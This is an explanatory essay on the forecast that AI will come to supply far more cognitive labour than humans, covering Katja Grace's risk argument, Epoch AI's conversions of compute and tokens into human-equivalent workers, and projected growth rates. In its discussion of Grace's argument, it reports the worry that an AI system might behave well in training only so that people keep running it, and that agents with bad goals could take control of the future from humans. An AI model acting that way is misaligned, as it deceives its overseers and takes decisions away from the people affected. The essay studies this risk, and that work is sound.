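# Why AI may come to do far more thinking than humans, and how that scale enters the argument for AI risk

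## The claim and the argument it belongs to

Cognitive labour is useful thinking directed at a goal, whether a brain or a machine does it. Human brains supplied nearly all of it until recently. AI systems now supply some, and one argument that AI is dangerous starts from the expectation that they will eventually supply far more than people do. Katja Grace, who works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, stated this expectation in *Will AI end everything?*, a talk she gave at an effective altruism conference in 2023. She asked how much new cognitive labour AI would add, and answered on her slide, "A lot more than human cognitive labor, eventually", followed by the line "So let's ignore".

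She estimated the chance that AI ruins the long-term future. The amount of AI thinking is the first quantity in her estimate, and the only one she didn't give a number.

### Thinking as a resource

In the talk she treated thinking as a resource, like petrol. A person has a year's worth of it each year, uses it for one purpose or another, and ends the year closer to some goals. With about 8 billion people alive, humanity produces about 8 billion person-years of thinking annually. Her broad sense of thinking included working out what to write in an email, but also the processing involved in crossing a room, such as seeing where the floor is, sensing how your weight is shifting and adjusting the next step.

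This breadth makes the comparison with machines somewhat ambiguous. A good part of those 8 billion years goes into moving human bodies, which software that drafts emails neither replaces nor adds to. "More than human cognitive labor" could therefore mean more than the whole human total, or more than just the desk work, such as writing, analysis and planning, which is a lower threshold. Grace did not choose between these readings, and didn't need to for her purposes, because she expected AI to far exceed both.

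Machines think using compute, or computing capacity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the chips, software and data centres that AI systems need, and notes that it can also mean the chips alone or the number of calculations a chip performs. The usual unit for those calculations is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic.

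Developers use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model, the program at the core of an AI system, by adjusting its internal numbers using very large amounts of data until it performs well. Inference is running the trained model to do work, and it is the part of the process that most resembles a person thinking for an hour. For example, a chatbot does inference when it uses what it learned about geography, transport and food to plan someone's trip.

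Language models read and write text in units called tokens. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens are about 75 words. A model can produce many more tokens than its visible answer contains, because "reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before they reply, and users don't see some of those steps. The steps use extra compute each time the model is run. According to Bengio and colleagues, they have brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. People can therefore adjust how much machine thinking goes into a question, and pay accordingly.

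### The short argument and the gap in it

The talk opened with a compressed version of a familiar argument for AI risk:

1. At some point people will build very smart AI.
2. Very smart AI will probably have goals, meaning outcomes in the world that it pushes towards.
3. Those goals will be bad.
4. Therefore the future will be bad.

A "bad" future here means a long-run outcome in which humans lose the chance to bring about what they value. Human extinction would be one, but so would a world in which people survive and AI systems decide everything that matters. She said she was mostly interested in this wider loss. An AI system's goal is bad if achieving it would produce an outcome that people dislike, or if the system would merely use up all the resources on something else, leaving none for human purposes.

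She did not accept the last step. All three premises could be true of a world that contains a few smart systems with bad goals, and everyone else, acting together, might still defeat them. If one such system could do the thinking of a thousand people, the human population could still do eight million times as much. Getting from the premises to the conclusion requires knowing how much AI there is and how much opposition it faces.

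Grace later developed the argument at greater length with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. They call the argument "suggestive but not watertight". The first objection they list is that its success is a quantitative matter, which depends on how much badly motivated AI there is, how its goals differ from human ones, how much smarter the systems are than everyone else, and how easily they can cause destruction.

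### The four questions

In place of the short argument Grace proposed a comparison. How much cognitive labour will be working towards bad futures, and how much towards good ones? She broke this into four questions:

1. How much new cognitive labour will there be?
2. How much of it will AI agents control?
3. What fraction of those agents' goals involve bad futures?
4. How much of all the labour, human labour included, serves good futures?

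She spent a few sentences on how much thinking AI will do. She put up a diagram, told the audience they didn't need to study it, and said that AI would probably come to produce much more thinking than humans do at some point. She would therefore talk about the new supply of thinking and set aside how its size compares with the old one. The rest of her estimate is in shares of a total whose size she never states. She hedged more in speech ("probably", "potentially") than on the slide, and gave no calculation in either.

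How much of the new labour AI agents will control depends on what counts as an agent, and the word has two uses that are easy to confuse. Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can adaptively carry out complex tasks, use tools and act on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a very similar definition that adds making plans, and its companion report on risk management lists new agents as a rapidly growing source of risk. These definitions concern what a system can do unsupervised. Grace uses the word for whatever controls how cognitive labour is used and has values it tries to advance, so in her argument an AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals and decides how its own thinking is used. Its opposite is a tool, such as a calculator or a map application,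 which does nothing until a person uses it. A coding system that works alone for hours on its owner's instructions is clearly an agent by the safety reports' definitions, but by Grace's it is one only to the extent that it directs some of that effort itself.

She treated agency as a matter of degree. A rock has none, humans are somewhere in the middle, with goals they pursue inconsistently, and at the far end is an imaginary being that evaluates every possible future and always picks the best action. Economic pressure pushes AI systems toward more agency, because handing over a goal takes less effort than operating a tool. She doubted that it pushes them all the way to that extreme. Someone who hires a wedding planner wants help with flowers and music, but does not want the planner to repair family quarrels to improve the seating plan.

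Agents might also appear without anyone intending to build them. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives better answers, and they cannot easily tell whether the resulting program is pursuing a goal. Models that learn by copying people may also pick up some human agency. She found most of these considerations ambiguous and settled on a middling guess.

Even an agent cannot use all of its thinking for its own goals. If people run a system because it is useful to them, and could switch to a competitor, it has to spend at least part of its effort on their tasks. Conversely, agents might gain control of some of the thinking that tools do. Her estimate has a separate term for each of these effects, and she says she made up the figures for both.

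She gave three reasons to worry that the agents' goals would be bad: good goals are hard to find, bad goals can look attractive to whoever builds the system, and nobody has a reliable way to give an AI system a chosen goal. She was not fully persuaded by the first. Part of the case for it is that goals compete for resources. If one host of a party wants as many cupcakes as possible and the other wants the best music, their goals conflict because they share a budget of $200. But many goals don't require all the available resources. Another part of the case is that the range of possible values is enormous, so an AI system's values will probably be wrong. She thought this was a poor argument, because the range of possible arrangements of metal is also enormous and people still make cars.

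She took the difficulty of instilling goals more seriously. Training can reward good behavior, but until deployment, a system that cares about its task may look identical to one that behaves well only so that people will keep running it. She called this argument important but said she did not understand it very well.

She gave the least attention to the share of labour that serves good futures, and she guessed at this term as well. People think about all sorts of things, most of which have no obvious bearing on the long run, so thinking that humans control doesn't necessarily serve a good future. The four answers also leave open whether the side with more cognitive labour wins, and she had doubts about that too.

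### What the claim commits one to

The claim that there will be "a lot more" cognitive labour is only a forecast of quantity. Someone could accept it and still expect very good results, because it doesn't cover who will control the new thinking or for what purpose. She introduces the danger only when she raises questions about agents and their goals.

The forecast also has no date. "Eventually" would be accurate whether AI overtook human thinking in five years or in a hundred and fifty. The reasoning that follows would be the same either way, because she asks only whether labour for bad futures exceeds labour for good ones "at some time". By 2026 she wrote that the new labour would arrive "soon", but still didn't name a year.

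She assumes that people carry on developing AI. In 2026 she tied the forecast to "the current path", and the claim could fail if governments halted development for good or it ran into some lasting obstacle. The rest of her argument would then not apply. The 2024 version makes a related assumption, that no one takes further special action to reduce the risk. It does not treat inaction as likely, but describes the default case so that people can decide whether to act.

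The claim could be true even if no single AI system is smarter than a person, because cognitive labour adds up across systems. Ten billion person-years of ordinarily competent work would exceed the present human total. The argument from cognitive labour differs here from the 2024 version, which assumes "superhuman AI", meaning systems that match or beat the best human at nearly every task and are far ahead at some of them. The short argument also began with very smart AI, but the claim about amount could hold if every AI system were about as able as a decent office worker, provided there were enough of them. Doubting that machines will ever outthink the best humans is therefore not a sufficient reason to reject it.

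### The restatement of April 2026

Three years after the talk, Grace (2026) presented the same picture, without the estimates, in a short essay titled *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*. She describes two developments, each with two parts.

One development is that thinking becomes an industrial product. She compares it to the beginning of farming, when people started growing plants deliberately instead of relying on those they found. Humanity has increased its supply of thinking before, by having more children and by giving people better concepts and tools. Both routes are slow. A larger population also wants more thinking done, and better tools still leave each person with only one brain.

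As the supply of thinking grows, who holds it also changes. Because thinking has always happened in people's heads, everyone gets a roughly equal share at birth. People sell much of theirs to employers, and the chief executive of a large company may indirectly control a million times as much as one person has. But people seldom sell all of it. They use the rest to follow politics, negotiate, and generally look after their own interests, and Grace thinks this remainder, which is large in total, may matter a good deal. Professional political spin already makes it hard for an ordinary person to work out what is going on, and it would be harder still against opponents who had bought vast amounts of thinking.

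The other development is the arrival of new agents, or "guys" as she calls them. Until now, adding an agent that mattered strategically meant someone having a baby, so the world's total could not change very fast. She allows that dogs are agents of a kind, but they do too little thinking to affect the human situation much. AI agents take almost no effort to create, and buyers will usually pay more for a system that can pursue a goal alone than for tools that need a human operator. She therefore expects an enormous number of them. The last part of her argument is about what these agents are like. Human newcomers, however foreign, have a great deal in common with the people already there. But with advanced AI on the current path, nobody knows very well how its mind works, what it values, or what it would do if humans could not stop it.

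She does not think that any of these changes would threaten extinction by itself. More cognitive labour "seems actively great", and a more unequal distribution of it seems to her bad but survivable. She worries about all of them happening at once. Thinking that no longer has to happen in human heads can become concentrated in a few places, just as a large new population of agents with unfamiliar values appears who could end up with it.

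The essay's conclusion rests on her expectation that the new labour will "mostly fall in the hands of the new guys". Her rough figures from 2023 don't support a claim that strong, since they gave AI agents control of only a minority of that labour. The essay explains why there may be a great many agents, but says much less about why they, rather than the people who own and run them, would end up directing most of the thinking. Work that an agent does for its owner adds to the owner's supply of thinking, and she allowed for this in the talk by counting only about half of an agent's effort as its own.

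## How AI thinking is counted in human terms, and how much there is now

Researchers measure human thinking in people and hours, but AI thinking in chips, arithmetic operations and tokens. To compare the two, they convert the AI measurements into human-equivalent workers. One such worker is the amount of AI activity needed to do as much of a given kind of thinking as one person working full time.

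The three common ways to convert AI thinking into human terms give very different answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI chips, models and spending, applied all three to OpenAI in October 2025. Depending on the method, OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 100,000 AI workers, 2.4 to 24 million, or 80 million.

### Dividing compute by the brain

The brain-based conversion treats the brain as a computer and divides the amount of arithmetic the chips can do by the amount needed to match one brain. The amount for a brain has to be estimated indirectly, because a brain doesn't do arithmetic the way a chip does. Joe Carlsmith reviewed such estimates in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In one method, he estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses, the connections between neurons, each second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce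 the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹.

For the chips, Epoch relied on press reports. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard measure) and used about 44% of them, some 480,000, to run models. Chips running a language model fall well short of their maximum speed, and Epoch assumed they reach 5% to 30% of it. That leaves about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. The rest is division:

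10²⁵ FLOP per day ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 116,000 brains

Epoch rounds this to 100,000. Dividing by the low end of Carlsmith's range, 10¹³, gives 12 million brains, and dividing by the high end, 10¹⁷, gives 1,200. At 10²¹, all the chips OpenAI used for inference would equal about a tenth of one brain. The calculation also compares a full day of chip time with a full day of brain time, but an employee works only about eight hours a day. Counted in working days, the central figure would be closer to 350,000.

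The same method gives an estimate for the whole world. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, rates the H100 chip at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so one chip at full speed matches Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI compute had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. That equals at most 15 million brains, or about one for every 500 people alive.

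The drawback of this conversion is that it would give the same answer if the chips were running a useless program. Carlsmith's condition about the right software matters because chips could do as much arithmetic as a brain without anyone knowing how to turn it into equally good thinking.

### Dividing tokens by human thought

The thinking-speed conversion divides the number of tokens an AI company's models generate in a day by the number a person "thinks" in a working day.

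Epoch estimated the number of tokens per day in two ways. The first started from computing power. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably uses 50 to 300 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) for each token. Each parameter requires two floating-point operations (FLOP), so a token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and 10²⁵ FLOP a day is enough for between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second started from usage. Epoch estimated that ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, assumed an average of 4,000 tokens each, and added a quarter for customers who connect their own software to the models, which gives 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. Google had reported 980 trillion a month that July, a little over 30 trillion a day, so the result is at least plausible.

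Epoch based its estimate of human thinking on a speed of about 380 words per minute, rather than on the words people speak or write, because people think far more than they say. Over eight hours this comes to roughly 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. Sometimes it is worth more. Epoch notes that GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a human translator would use in thought. In other work, a GPT-5 token is worth much less.

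### Dividing tokens by finished tasks

The task-based conversion avoids this problem by comparing results. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures them on software tasks for which it knows how long a human takes, such as debugging a program, which might take a programmer an hour. Epoch found that GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a human an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would therefore take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would cover the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

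At Epoch's figure for human thinking speed, a person gets through about 30,000 tokens in an hour. GPT-5 therefore used between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as the programmer to do the same job. Even so, Epoch put the cost of the hour's work at $1 to $10 for GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer.

This conversion is the closest of the three to the definition of a human-equivalent worker, because it starts from work that a person and a machine have both done. But it only covers tasks that AI can complete, and METR's are mostly software tasks. GPT-5 might use far more or far fewer tokens per hour of human work when it drafts a contract or plans a marketing campaign.

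### Why the answers are so far apart

Epoch combined the thinking-speed and task-based conversions into a median estimate of the equivalent of 7 million workers for OpenAI, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. By comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and the leading AI companies together have perhaps 10,000.

The brain-based figure of 100,000 is about 70 times smaller than the median. (Epoch says it is around 500 times smaller, which doesn't match its own numbers.) Most of the gap arises because producing a token takes so little compute. A person thinking at 380 words per minute produces about 8 tokens a second. GPT-5 can match that rate using between 10¹² and 5 × 10¹² FLOP per second, hundreds of times less than Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

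One possible reason is that language models need much less arithmetic than a brain to produce the same thought. Another is that the brain does much besides thinking in words. Carlsmith's estimate covers all of it, including the seeing and balancing that Grace counted as thinking when someone crosses a room. The token-based conversions cover only thinking that ends up as text. So the brain-based figure better fits her broad meaning of cognitive labour, while the token-based figures better fit desk work.

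Some well-known estimates simply count how many copies of a model could run on the computers that trained it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this for GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, so the computers could do about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At 10¹² FLOP per token, they could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. That speed is close to Epoch's estimate of the speed of human thought, so his method is the thinking-speed conversion applied to a single group of computers.

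Others have used similar reasoning about future systems that could do almost anything a professional can. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, suggested perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. The shortcut probably gives too low a number for what a company could do, since it leaves out the chips the company already uses to serve customers and any others it could rent.

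The 2025 estimate is also out of date. Epoch AI has since put OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about 50% more than the estimate assumed. If nothing else had changed, the median would rise from 7 million workers to about 11 million. Yet 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimated 6.8 million for the entire world. So estimates made within six months of each other can differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on their assumptions.

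### The 2026 count of agents

Epoch's newest count, published on 2 October 2026, doesn't begin with arithmetic or tokens. It asks how many AI agents could run at the same time on the chips that manufacturers ship through 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page that lists its reports on the subject, gives the answer as 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, or billions using efficient open models. (An open model is one whose developer lets anyone download and run it.)

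Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count each continuously running session as one agent. They have in mind the kind of model that powers coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip, limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Epoch therefore used projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300s, recent Nvidia chips from the Blackwell generation, it could supply. Multiplying the number of chips by the number of agents each can run gives the total number of agents.

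Memory also affects how many agents can share a chip. To write each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of everything in the session so far. All the agents on a machine can share one reading of the parameters, but each needs its own record. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives an example, using a rack of 72 Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A session of about 8,500 tokens adds roughly 0.27 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576,000 gigabytes per second. With *B* sessions running at once, the reading for each token takes:

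(500 + 0.27 × *B*) ÷ 576,000 seconds

With only a few sessions, a rack spends nearly all its time reading the parameters, so adding another session takes very little extra time. Beyond about 870 sessions, the rack's arithmetic capacity becomes the limit, and each further session slows down the rest. Longer sessions need more memory and arithmetic, so a rack can serve fewer of them.

Longer inputs can cut the output of the same chips running the same model by a factor of 40. Epoch estimated how many tokens a second all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they ran only this model. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could produce 20 billion. With 25,000 tokens of input, about average for coding agents, this falls to 6 billion, and with 128,000 it falls to 500 million.

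Benchmarks of agents per chip show a similar sensitivity. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real coding sessions to find the largest number of agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, each GB300 ran 57.5 agents in this test, about 41 times as many as the 1.4 on the older H200. Epoch's own index of chip performance rates the GB300 at only eight times the H200, and even that may overstate the newer chip's performance. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that a GB300 running the model Kimi K3 produced about half the output the index predicts.

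Li and Bye converted agents into equivalent full-time workers by comparing the hours they can work. An agent can run for all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week. On this basis, 33 to 171 million frontier agents would supply the hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, matching the hours of 8 billion full-time workers.

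Hours are a rather crude measure, but they can be checked against the conversions from 2025. An agent writing nonstop at 35 tokens a second, which Epoch considers about the slowest speed users will accept, would produce 3 million tokens a day. That equals 13 workers by thinking speed, but between 0.4 and 4 by finished tasks if the agent uses tokens about as efficiently as GPT-5 did. Li and Bye's estimate of 4.2 workers, based on hours alone, is therefore around the top of the task-based range.

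### From capacity to use

All of these are estimates of what hardware could do. Epoch AI notes that its memory data covers the chips companies ship, not the ones in use. Chips go into service after a delay, and some may never be used. Li and Bye also allow for the time it takes to build data centres.

Companies also need their chips for work other than running agents. Dean expected that the leading AI company in 2027 would use about 6% of its compute to run its AI researchers, and much larger shares to train models, generate training data and carry out the researchers' experiments. To estimate what the new hardware might earn, Li and Bye assumed that only 20% of it would do work that customers pay for. If only 20% of the hardware ran agents, the figure of 33 to 171 million agents would fall to roughly 7 to 34 million.

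There also has to be enough work for the agents. Li and Bye call this the key uncertainty and think there could be a glut. In May 2026, however, Epoch was worried about a shortage, because demand for tokens seemed to be growing faster than the capacity to produce them. These views are compatible because the May analysis covered existing chips, while Li and Bye's October report covered hardware that will arrive by the end of 2027. But neither shows that companies will use everything they build.

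Actual use is also hard to measure, because published token counts usually combine the text a model reads with the text it writes, and agents read the same text over and over. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens agents used on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, came from prompts the system had already processed and stored. One consultancy found that 96% of its own agents' input was old conversation. A person writing a reply to a contract doesn't reread the whole contract before each sentence, so counting all of these tokens as thinking would be misleading.

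Estimates of how many workers Meta's AI use is equivalent to depend heavily on the method. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch assumed that 25 tokens were read for every one written, which leaves about 1 million written tokens per employee per day. That is equivalent to four extra workers per employee when measured by thinking speed, but only between an eighth of a worker and one and a quarter when measured by finished tasks.

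### What a head count hides

A human-equivalent worker is equivalent only for some kinds of work. Epoch stresses that its 7 million workers could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because many tasks are beyond current AI however much compute it has. Most jobs include some of these tasks. If an AI system can do nine-tenths of an accountant's tasks, ten copies of it still can't do the remaining tenth. Epoch also expects AI to do some things that no person could, which a conversion into human workers can't count.

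Error rates are hard to include in the count. Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which agents succeeded at about 66% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work. That is close to the human rate, which a March 2026 post on 01.me gives as 72.4%. The same post puts the best agent at 72.7%. Failures still affect the count. If an agent succeeds half the time, each finished task takes twice as many tokens. The results also have to be checked, and if a human does the checking, some of the saving is lost.

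Agents work at very different speeds depending on the task. 01.me suggests that they produce code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as people, so the 6.8 million digital employees it counts might do as much of this work as 68 to 680 million humans. When agents have to click through menus in desktop software, they are no faster than a person and need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. Multiplying by speed makes sense if the head count is the number of running sessions. If the head count is derived from tokens, multiplying by speed would count it twice, because a faster session writes more tokens.

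Speed and number of copies also have different effects. Dean forecast that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed. That is as much thinking as 50 million copies would do at human speed. But if the steps of a task must be done in order, the fast copies would finish it in a fiftieth of the time that human-speed copies would take, and 50 million human-speed copies might finish no sooner than one.

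Quality is probably the hardest part to put into a single number. According to Epoch's 2026 report, the same hardware could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents or 1.9 billion agents on an efficient open model, so the chips' owner can choose between fewer, better workers and more, weaker ones. The larger number may be worth more for routine work but nothing for a problem that only the best models can solve. A count of human workers also treats a trainee and a Nobel laureate as equal, but a company can change the mix of its AI workers in an afternoon by switching models.

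A count of workers also differs from a count of individuals, since very many individual AI systems could do little work, or a few could do a great deal. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2025) estimates the number of individuals, meaning AI systems with observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence, that there may be in the coming decades.

### AI against the human total

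Grace's claim depends on the ratio of total AI cognitive labour to total human cognitive labour (R). When R reaches 1 for some kind of thinking, AI and humans do equal amounts of it.

For desk work, AI is often compared with the world's knowledge workers, usually estimated at about 1 billion. 01.me's figures imply a similar number, since it calls 6.8 million digital employees 0.7% of the total. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on which occupations count as knowledge work. Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million for the United States alone, which makes 1 billion worldwide plausible, but only as a rough order of magnitude. For Grace's broader sense of thinking, the comparison is with all 8 billion people.

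The best available estimate of worldwide use, from the research firm Exponential View, is that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, as Epoch reported in May 2026. If AI systems read eight tokens for every one they wrote, the ratio Epoch applied to Google, they were writing about 48 trillion tokens a day. The table below converts this figure, and several of the others, into equivalent numbers of human workers. All rows except the first are simple arithmetic on Epoch's inputs.

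| What the count covers | Human-equivalent workers | Share of 1 billion knowledge workers |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips at full speed, converted by brain (January 2026) | up to 15 million | 1.5% |
| Tokens written worldwide, converted by task (early 2026) | 6 to 60 million | 0.6% to 6% |
| Tokens written worldwide, converted by thinking speed (early 2026) | 200 million | 20% |
| Tokens read and written worldwide, converted by thinking speed (early 2026) | 1.8 billion | 180% |
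| Capacity of Blackwell chips in long sessions, converted by task (end of 2025) | 5 to 54 million | 0.5% to 5% |
| Capacity of Blackwell chips on short requests, converted by thinking speed (end of 2025) | 7 billion | 700% |

The AI total is well below the human total in every row that uses finished tasks or brains, and less far below it when the count covers only the tokens that models write. It exceeds the number of knowledge workers in two cases. One counts everything that models read, most of which may be rereading. The other assumes that every Blackwell chip spends all its time on short requests, and that each token is worth as much as a token of human thought, which seems too generous judging by METR's tasks.

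The usage figures are several months old, and demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year, so usage may have been three or more times as high by the autumn of 2026. That would still leave AI well short of the equivalent of a billion workers on the task-based conversion, but approaching that number on the thinking-speed conversion.

The comparison with all human thinking is less close than the 8 billion figure suggests, because people also think outside working hours. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has 112 waking hours a week, almost as many as three full-time jobs. A count that includes nights and weekends for agents should include them for humans too. Epoch thinks the hardware shipped through 2027 could run 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents, which would work about 320 billion hours a week, while 8 billion people are awake for about 900 billion hours a week.

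## Why the supply of AI thinking grows faster than the human supply

By most of these counts, people still do far more thinking than AI systems. How long that lasts depends on how fast each supply grows, and the two grow in very different ways.

It takes about twenty years to raise and educate a human thinker, and closer to thirty for a research scientist. The number of people who can start a career in the late 2040s therefore depends on how many children are born now. Grace pointed out that those people will also add to the demand for thinking.

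A trained AI model is a file that can be copied. Kimi K2.6, the open model in Epoch's example of a rack of chips, takes up 500 gigabytes, and anyone with a fast connection can download it in an afternoon. Its developer paid to train it once, and the number of copies that can run now depends mostly on how many chips are available. When a better model comes out, chip owners can load it onto all their chips, whereas a better way of teaching physics reaches people one class at a time. The supply of AI thinking therefore grows both when manufacturers ship more chips and when developers get more useful thinking out of each chip.

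The world's population grows by a little under 1% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), an essay on how AI could speed up technological change, estimates that the number of researchers grows faster, at about 4% a year. It also estimates that there are roughly ten million working researchers, or about one person in 800, so countries could keep training a larger share of their people for research for a long time. But people who become researchers would otherwise have been thinking about something else, so most of that growth redirects human thinking without adding to it. Total human thinking grows at closer to 1% a year, so using 4% in a comparison with AI favors the human side.

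### The estimate of 25 times a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort, which they define as the number of remote human researchers it would take to match what all AI systems contribute to research. This excludes AI systems' other cognitive labour, such as drafting emails and answering customers' questions. They assume only that a significant fraction of AI work goes into research. If that fraction stays the same, research effort grows at the same rate as total AI cognitive labour.

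Their basic estimate multiplies two factors:

2.5 (growth in inference compute) × 10 (growth in inference efficiency) = 25 times a year

They give only a very rough figure for the first factor. The second is how much more work of a given quality the same capacity can do a year later. They put this increase at roughly tenfold a year and support the figure with prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when it came out in late 2022. By early 2025, a faster model with a better score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall in under three years.

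They also support it with an argument about training. Each year, developers were using about 4.5 times as much compute for their largest training runs, and better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three. Together, these trends raise "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year. As a very rough rule, they say, doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model of a given ability, so inference efficiency should also improve about tenfold a year.

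MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25 is probably too low. It leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason for longer. Anthropic informally estimates that these add another factor of three a year, which would bring the total to 75. The estimate of 25 also assumes that developers use all progress to run more AI researchers of the same ability, but they could run fewer, smarter ones instead. These might well achieve more, since in some fields the best human researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues.

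### What "600 times faster" means

From these figures, they conclude that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort. They get this number by dividing one growth percentage by the other. Something that becomes 25 times as large has grown by 2,400%, which is 600 times 4%.

The ratio in this comparison depends on the period chosen. At the same rates, AI research effort grows by about 31% in a month and the number of researchers by about 0.33%, a ratio of only about 94. Over ten years, the ratio would be in the hundreds of trillions. It rises with the length of the period because compounding increases the larger percentage more than the smaller one, even though neither growth rate changes.

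Logarithms avoid this problem, because they turn repeated multiplication into addition:

ln 25 ÷ ln 1.04 ≈ 3.22 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 82

Growing 25-fold a year, AI research effort doubles every 79 days, while the number of human researchers takes almost 18 years to double. By this measure, AI research effort is growing about 82 times as fast, and the ratio is the same over a month, a year or a decade. The difference is still enormous, but the smaller number matters when estimating how much AI progress would have to slow for humans to keep their lead.

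### The scenarios

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect the current rates to last. They think training runs could become about 10,000 times larger before a lack of power or some other limit stops their growth, probably within a decade. They use this estimate to project average growth over the next ten years. In their moderate scenario, improvement in algorithms slows along with growth in the size of training runs. In their rapid scenario, AI systems improve AI software, and the resulting better systems improve it further.

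They also made two projections for the decade after parity, when AI research effort equals the human total. The conservative one assumes that AI reaches parity only once training runs can no longer grow, that AI does not speed up its own improvement, and that inference compute and efficiency grow about 30% more slowly than today. The aggressive one assumes that parity comes soon, while training runs still have plenty of room to grow.

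| Scenario | Training compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Inference compute, per year | AI research effort, per year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates in early 2025 | 4.5× | 3× | 2.5× | at least 25× | not projected |
| Moderate | 2.5× | 2× | 2.5× | at least 12× | 10¹¹ |
| Rapid | 2.5× | 8× | 2.5× | at least 50× | 10¹⁷ |
| Conservative, after parity | no growth | 2.5× | 2× | 5× | 10⁷ |
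| Aggressive, after parity | 2× | 5× | 2.5× | 25× | 10¹⁴ |

The paper's text and tables differ in two places. For the rapid scenario, the text gives a total of 10¹⁶, a tenth of the figure in the table. For slow growth after parity, one passage gives a ten-billion-fold increase, while the table gives a ten-million-fold increase. Neither difference affects the paper's conclusion, but the totals are clearly rough. A small change in an annual rate has a very large effect on the total after ten years of compounding.

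Even in the conservative case, AI research effort grows ten million-fold in the decade after it matches the effort of all human researchers combined. In logarithmic terms, that is about 41 times as fast as the number of human researchers grows, which is half the current ratio between the two growth rates.

### Whether a larger training run counts as more research

In each scenario, AI research effort is roughly the product of the three factors before it, so making a training run ten times as large multiplies the estimated research effort by ten, even if the number of chips running the finished model stays the same. This step is the most doubtful part of the estimate, because it depends entirely on the rule that doubling effective training compute halves the compute needed to run a model.

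Price data can be used to check the rule. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) calculates the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, by multiplying the number of tokens the model used by archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It then estimates how fast the cost of a given score fell among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance. On tests of science, mathematics and software engineering, the cost fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

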